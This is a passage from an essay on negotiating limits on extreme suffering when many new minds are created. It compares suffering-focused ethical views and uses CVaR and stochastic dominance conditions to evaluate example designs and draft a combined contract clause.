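A suffering-focused party can bargain more easily than its principles suggest. It would not accept one additional victim for any amount of growth, but the agreement does not require that trade. The party is comparing 90,000 expected victims with 10,000 or 1,000, and it prefers the smaller number. Its bargaining position may be rather weak, because it would give up any amount of lesser goods to reduce the expected number from 1,000 to 999. A growth-oriented party that knew this could demand a great deal for a small improvement.

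How the parties present the deal may also matter. Tomasik observes that people often become less willing to compromise on a sacred value when offered money for it, but are more open to exchanging it for another sacred value. A lexical party might take offense at an offer of resources for a looser cap, but might consider an offer to relieve extreme suffering that already exists, for example among animals.

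### Extra weight on worse futures

A party that gives extra weight to worse futures could endorse a weighted average of the expectation and CVaR without committing itself to the argument for hastening extinction. CVaR alone would represent its values poorly, because changes outside the tail do not affect CVaR. The table shows how a party that weights the expectation and CVaR equally would judge the earlier deal.

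| Outcome | Expected victims | CVaR of K over the worst 10⁻⁶ | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 90,000 | about 101,600 | about 95,800 |
| Deal that leads to design A | 1,000 | about 1,160 | about 1,080 |
| Deal that leads to design B | 1,000 | 10⁶ | about 500,000 |
| Deal that leads to design C | 1,000 | 10⁹ | about 500 million |

This party should sign if it expects design A and refuse if it expects B or C, even though all three reduce expected victims by 99%. A cap of 1,000 expected victims would allow any of them, so the party needs a limit on the tail before it can safely agree to a limit on the expected number.

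### Suffering that no good can offset

Some people believe that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. They may ask us to imagine living through every life in a possible world, one after another, and to consider whether any amount of bliss would persuade us to accept a lifetime of the worst torture as well. Vinding, in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, argues that people who think happiness can compensate for suffering rarely explain in what sense pleasure is supposed to cancel it out. He also questions whether some people's good lives can justify the miserable lives of others.

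This view is about suffering and happiness, so it does not by itself rank extreme suffering above milder suffering. But it requires a measure of suffering that does not fall when the growth-oriented party adds happy minds. K, D and S meet this requirement, but net welfare and average suffering per mind do not.

Leaving happiness out also avoids an argument about how good ordinary lives are. Vinding cites a small pilot study by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who contacted students at random moments and asked whether they would relive the experience they had just had. On average, they said no 72% of the time. Metzinger does not treat the result as significant, but it suggests that it might be hard to agree on a credit for flourishing.

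People with this view will find it harder to endorse any limit above zero. Suppose a one-in-ten-billion risk of a tortured life is acceptable in exchange for one blissful life. Accepting that trade ten billion times would produce, on average, one tortured life and ten billion blissful ones. Anyone who rejects that combined outcome seems to have to reject the tiny risk too. They could still agree to a cap because it would reduce extreme suffering below the level expected without an agreement, while denying that growth justifies the suffering that remains.

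The objection that a sharp threshold is arbitrary applies to this view too. One reply is that the happiness needed to outweigh suffering rises without limit as the suffering approaches the threshold, so a mind at −9.99 already requires an astronomical amount. Anyone who gives this reply should find caps on K and D unsatisfactory, because they count a mind at −9.99 as zero. They would want a milder threshold, or a cap on S with weights that rise steeply.

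### Risk without consent

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, argues that some ways of imposing risk are especially wrong, depending on whether the possible harm is extreme, whether the people exposed have consented, whether someone else benefits, and whether that beneficiary makes the decision. It is also worse to impose the risk for a "pure benefit", meaning one that does not reduce anything bad. For example, a driver may put pedestrians at slightly greater risk to get an injured person to hospital in time to prevent chronic pain. Driving like that just to make someone's pleasure more intense would be much harder to justify.

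The growth-oriented party's plan has most of these features. Minds that do not exist yet cannot consent, and the possible harm is extreme. Knutsson suggests that being created with a good life may be a pure benefit, since it need not reduce anything bad. He adds that a terrible long-run future would probably contain different individuals from a wonderful one, so the victims of the terrible future would never have had a chance of the good lives. This last point is weaker for design C, because the same minds might flourish or suffer depending on whether the hidden flaw takes effect, so each victim would have had a chance of flourishing.

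The argument may rule out all three kinds of limit, because each permits some risk of extreme suffering for the sake of growth. Lowering the cap makes the harm smaller or less likely, but those exposed to the risk still have not consented to it, and the benefit is still a pure one. Knutsson thinks imposing a risk needs a justification beyond larger benefits to other people, though he does not claim it is always wrong. He concludes that people who want to create positive value should mostly keep to measures that do not raise the risk of severe, large-scale suffering, and preferably lower it.

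For a welfare floor, that standard would compare the risk of extreme suffering if the plan goes ahead with the risk if nobody carries it out. A plan to create a trillion minds could hardly pass unless the minds would also prevent a good deal of suffering, for instance by curing diseases, in which case the benefit would no longer be pure.

The growth-oriented party could object that the argument also counts against having children, who cannot consent to the risk of a terrible life. Knutsson seems fairly comfortable with that implication. He calls not creating beings an exceptionally effective way to spare them personal disasters, and notes that deciding not to have a child may not count as imposing a risk on anyone. Many people will see the implication as a reason to reject one of his premises.

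Someone who accepts the argument might still sign an agreement because, as Ord points out, moral constraints on a person's own conduct allow deals about what others do. A party could refuse to help create the minds but agree to stop opposing the project in return for safeguards, as long as it does not think that ending its opposition would amount to imposing the risk. But the minds would have neither consented to the deal nor taken part in it, and Ord notes that a deal can make things worse from the point of view of those left out of it.

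### Comparing whole distributions

People who disagree about the right measure may still agree that one plan is better than another. Suppose v(K) is how bad someone considers a future with K victims. Then

E[v(K)] = v(0) + Σ (v(k + 1) − v(k)) × P(K > k)

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For anyone who prefers fewer victims, none of the differences v(k + 1) − v(k) is negative. If a plan has an equal or lower probability of exceeding every number of victims, it therefore has an equal or lower expected badness for all of these people, whatever else they disagree about. This relation is first-order stochastic dominance.

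Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2004), in *Optimization with stochastic dominance constraints*, introduced problems in which someone looks for the best plan that dominates a chosen benchmark. If the benchmark has a random number of victims Y, the first-order version of the constraint is

P(K > k) ≤ P(Y > k) for every k.

Dentcheva, Henrion and Ruszczyński write the first-order dominance condition as a continuum of probability constraints in *Stability and sensitivity of optimization problems with first order stochastic dominance constraints*. The earlier series of three limits was a rough version of this condition.

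A weaker condition is enough for people who think that each additional victim is at least as bad as the one before. Their v rises at a constant or increasing rate, and we can build any such function by adding up terms of the form (K − t)⁺ with positive weights, plus a constant. They all agree that a plan is at least as good as the benchmark if

E[(K − t)⁺] ≤ E[(Y − t)⁺] for every t.

*A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* (2024) calls this the increasing convex order. It is second-order stochastic dominance adapted to losses, and insurers call it the stop-loss order because each side is the expected amount by which a loss exceeds t. Dentcheva and Yi (2025), in *Relaxation of stochastic dominance constraints via optimal mass transport*, explain that the second-order condition is equivalent to CVaR conditions at all levels. For a welfare floor, this means the plan's CVaR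 must be no higher than the benchmark's at every tail fraction. Any plan that meets the first-order condition also meets this one.

The CVaR condition also covers people who weight futures by rank, as in Buchak's theory, if they always give more weight to worse futures. *Inverse stochastic dominance constraints and rank dependent expected utility theory* (Dentcheva and Ruszczyński, 2004) describes second-order dominance in terms of such preferences.

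#### Testing the three designs

The first-order condition does not rank any two of the three designs. Design A is the most likely to have at least one victim, but C is the most likely to have more than a million. The condition cannot rank designs with equal expectations, because E[K] is the sum of P(K > k) over all k, and lowering some of those probabilities without raising any would lower the expectation.

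Like catastrophe aversion, the CVaR condition ranks A above B for practical purposes, and both above C. The parties could ignore the remote possibility that more than a million minds in A fail independently by applying the test only down to a stated tail fraction. Dentcheva and colleagues also enforce their constraint over a limited range, though for technical reasons.

The table shows the expected badness of each design for people with different attitudes to numbers.

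| How bad K victims are | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if there is any victim, otherwise 0 | almost 1 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁹ |
| √K | about 32 | 1 | 0.001 |
| K | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| K² | about 10⁶ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁵ |

Someone who thinks that each additional victim matters less than the last will prefer C, and dominance does nothing to settle that disagreement.

#### The no-deal baseline as a benchmark

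A deal will attract a wide range of suffering-focused parties if its outcome dominates the one they expect without it. In the earlier example, without a deal they expected no victims with probability 10% and about 100,000 with probability 90%. Design A meets the CVaR condition against this benchmark, so any party that considers each additional victim at least as bad as the one before can sign. Designs B and C fail the condition because their worst outcomes are far worse than 100,000 victims.

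Design A still fails the first-order condition because it makes at least one victim almost certain, whereas refusing the deal leaves a 10% chance of no victims. A party that cares only whether anyone suffers should refuse, even though the deal would reduce the expected number of victims by about 89,000. Tomasik describes a similar attitude to good outcomes, in which someone who thinks a happy brain's value grows with the square of its size would prefer a 50% chance of getting all the available matter to a guarantee of half.

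Only a rather extreme view of how badness grows with the number of victims supports refusing to sign here. If K victims are K^a times as bad as one, signing is better whenever a is above about 0.023. At that value, a hundred times as many victims is only 11% worse.

#### When nothing meets the benchmark

The parties may choose a benchmark that no plan can reach. Dentcheva and Yi mention radiation therapy, where an ideal distribution of doses may be unattainable. They look for the achievable plan that is closest to dominating the benchmark, and measure closeness by how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. If the benchmark is a world with no victims, the distance is E[K], because the probability of each future with K victims has to move a distance of K to reach zero. A party whose ideal is zero victims could therefore accept a cap on expected victims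 as a limit on how far the plan falls short of that ideal.

A full dominance constraint may be too demanding to negotiate or check. It combines many probability constraints, which Dentcheva and colleagues warn create particular difficulties for analysis and computation. The parties could instead agree on a few conditions that cover most of their concerns.

### A combined clause

Suppose each victim in the example designs falls 10 units below the threshold for the same length of time. The clause might read as follows:

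- The expected total depth, E[D], must be at most 20,000 over the whole life of the plan.
- The CVaR of D over the worst 10⁻⁶ of probability must be at most 10⁸.
- No mind may have a probability above 10⁻⁸ of falling below the threshold, given what the builder knows when it creates that mind.

| Design | E[D] | CVaR of D | Highest risk to one mind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | about 11,600 | 10⁻⁹ | Passes |
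| A with five times the failure rate | 50,000 | about 54,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | Fails on E[D] |
| B, random batch | 10,000 | 10⁷ | 10⁻⁹ | Passes |
| B, known batch | 10,000 | 10⁷ | 10⁻³ | Fails on individual risk |
| C | 10,000 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ | Fails on CVaR |

The cap on expected depth accounts for both the number of victims and how badly they suffer, and the parties can divide it among settlements. Adding happy minds does not reduce the suffering it measures. For the growth-oriented party, the main drawback is that the cap is fixed, so safety has to improve as the population grows.

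That cap alone would allow a CVaR of up to 2 × 10¹⁰. The separate CVaR cap is 200 times stricter and mainly restricts shared faults. Design C would pass only if its builder reduced the probability of total failure from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹¹. To do that, the builder might have to give up cheap systems that reach every mind at once, such as universal repair, or pay for several independent versions of the code.

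A plan meets the first two caps if and only if it satisfies a dominance condition, which requires its CVaR to be no higher than a benchmark future's at every tail fraction from 10⁻⁶ to 1. The benchmark has a 1-in-5,000 chance of ten million victims and otherwise none. The caps give less protection within the worst millionth of outcomes, by probability, where they would still allow a 10⁻⁹ chance of ten billion victims.

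The limit on individual risk prevents a builder from putting nearly all the danger on a few known minds. It is easy to meet if the builder can spread the risk, but spreading it does not reduce the expected number of victims. The limit could also make testing difficult. A pilot with 1,000 minds, each at a risk of 10⁻³, would add only 10 to expected depth but would exceed the individual limit by a factor of 100,000. The builder would have to run its early tests on components that cannot suffer, or negotiate an exception that exposes the test minds to the higher risk.

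Providing evidence of safety may be the largest burden. In the earlier example, a 10⁻⁴ chance of error in the safety analysis added a million expected victims, or 10 million units of expected depth, which is 500 times the cap. A second independent analysis would reduce this to 1,000 units, but the CVaR would still be about 10⁹, ten times its cap. The builder could meet the CVaR cap by creating minds in stages, if any error would be discovered while only 1% of the planned population was running, but this would delay much of the growth.

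Several suffering-focused parties would still have reasons to refuse, and others would sign without endorsing the clause:

| Position | Main objection to the clause | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs suffering by its total | It places no limit on suffering above the threshold | Signs if total suffering would be lower than without a deal, or asks for a cap on E[S] |
| Lexical priority for extreme suffering | The caps are above zero | Signs if expected extreme suffering falls |
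| Extra weight on worse futures | It gives less protection within the rarest millionth | Could endorse the form of the clause, and may ask for another CVaR cap |
| No good can offset extreme suffering | It allows some extreme suffering for the sake of growth | Signs as a compromise |
| Objects to risk without consent | The minds have not agreed to any risk | Refuses to take part in building, but might stop opposing a safer plan |
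| Cares only whether there is any victim | It admits design A and excludes C | Refuses if the deal makes a victim more likely |
| Zero tolerance for risk | No physical design can comply | Refuses |

The growth-oriented party may also refuse. In the bargaining example, it would sign only if the extra safety work, the delays and the restrictions on shared systems reduced the growth it wanted by less than a tenth. If they reduced it by more, the parties could loosen the numerical limits, or the suffering-focused party could offer something in return.
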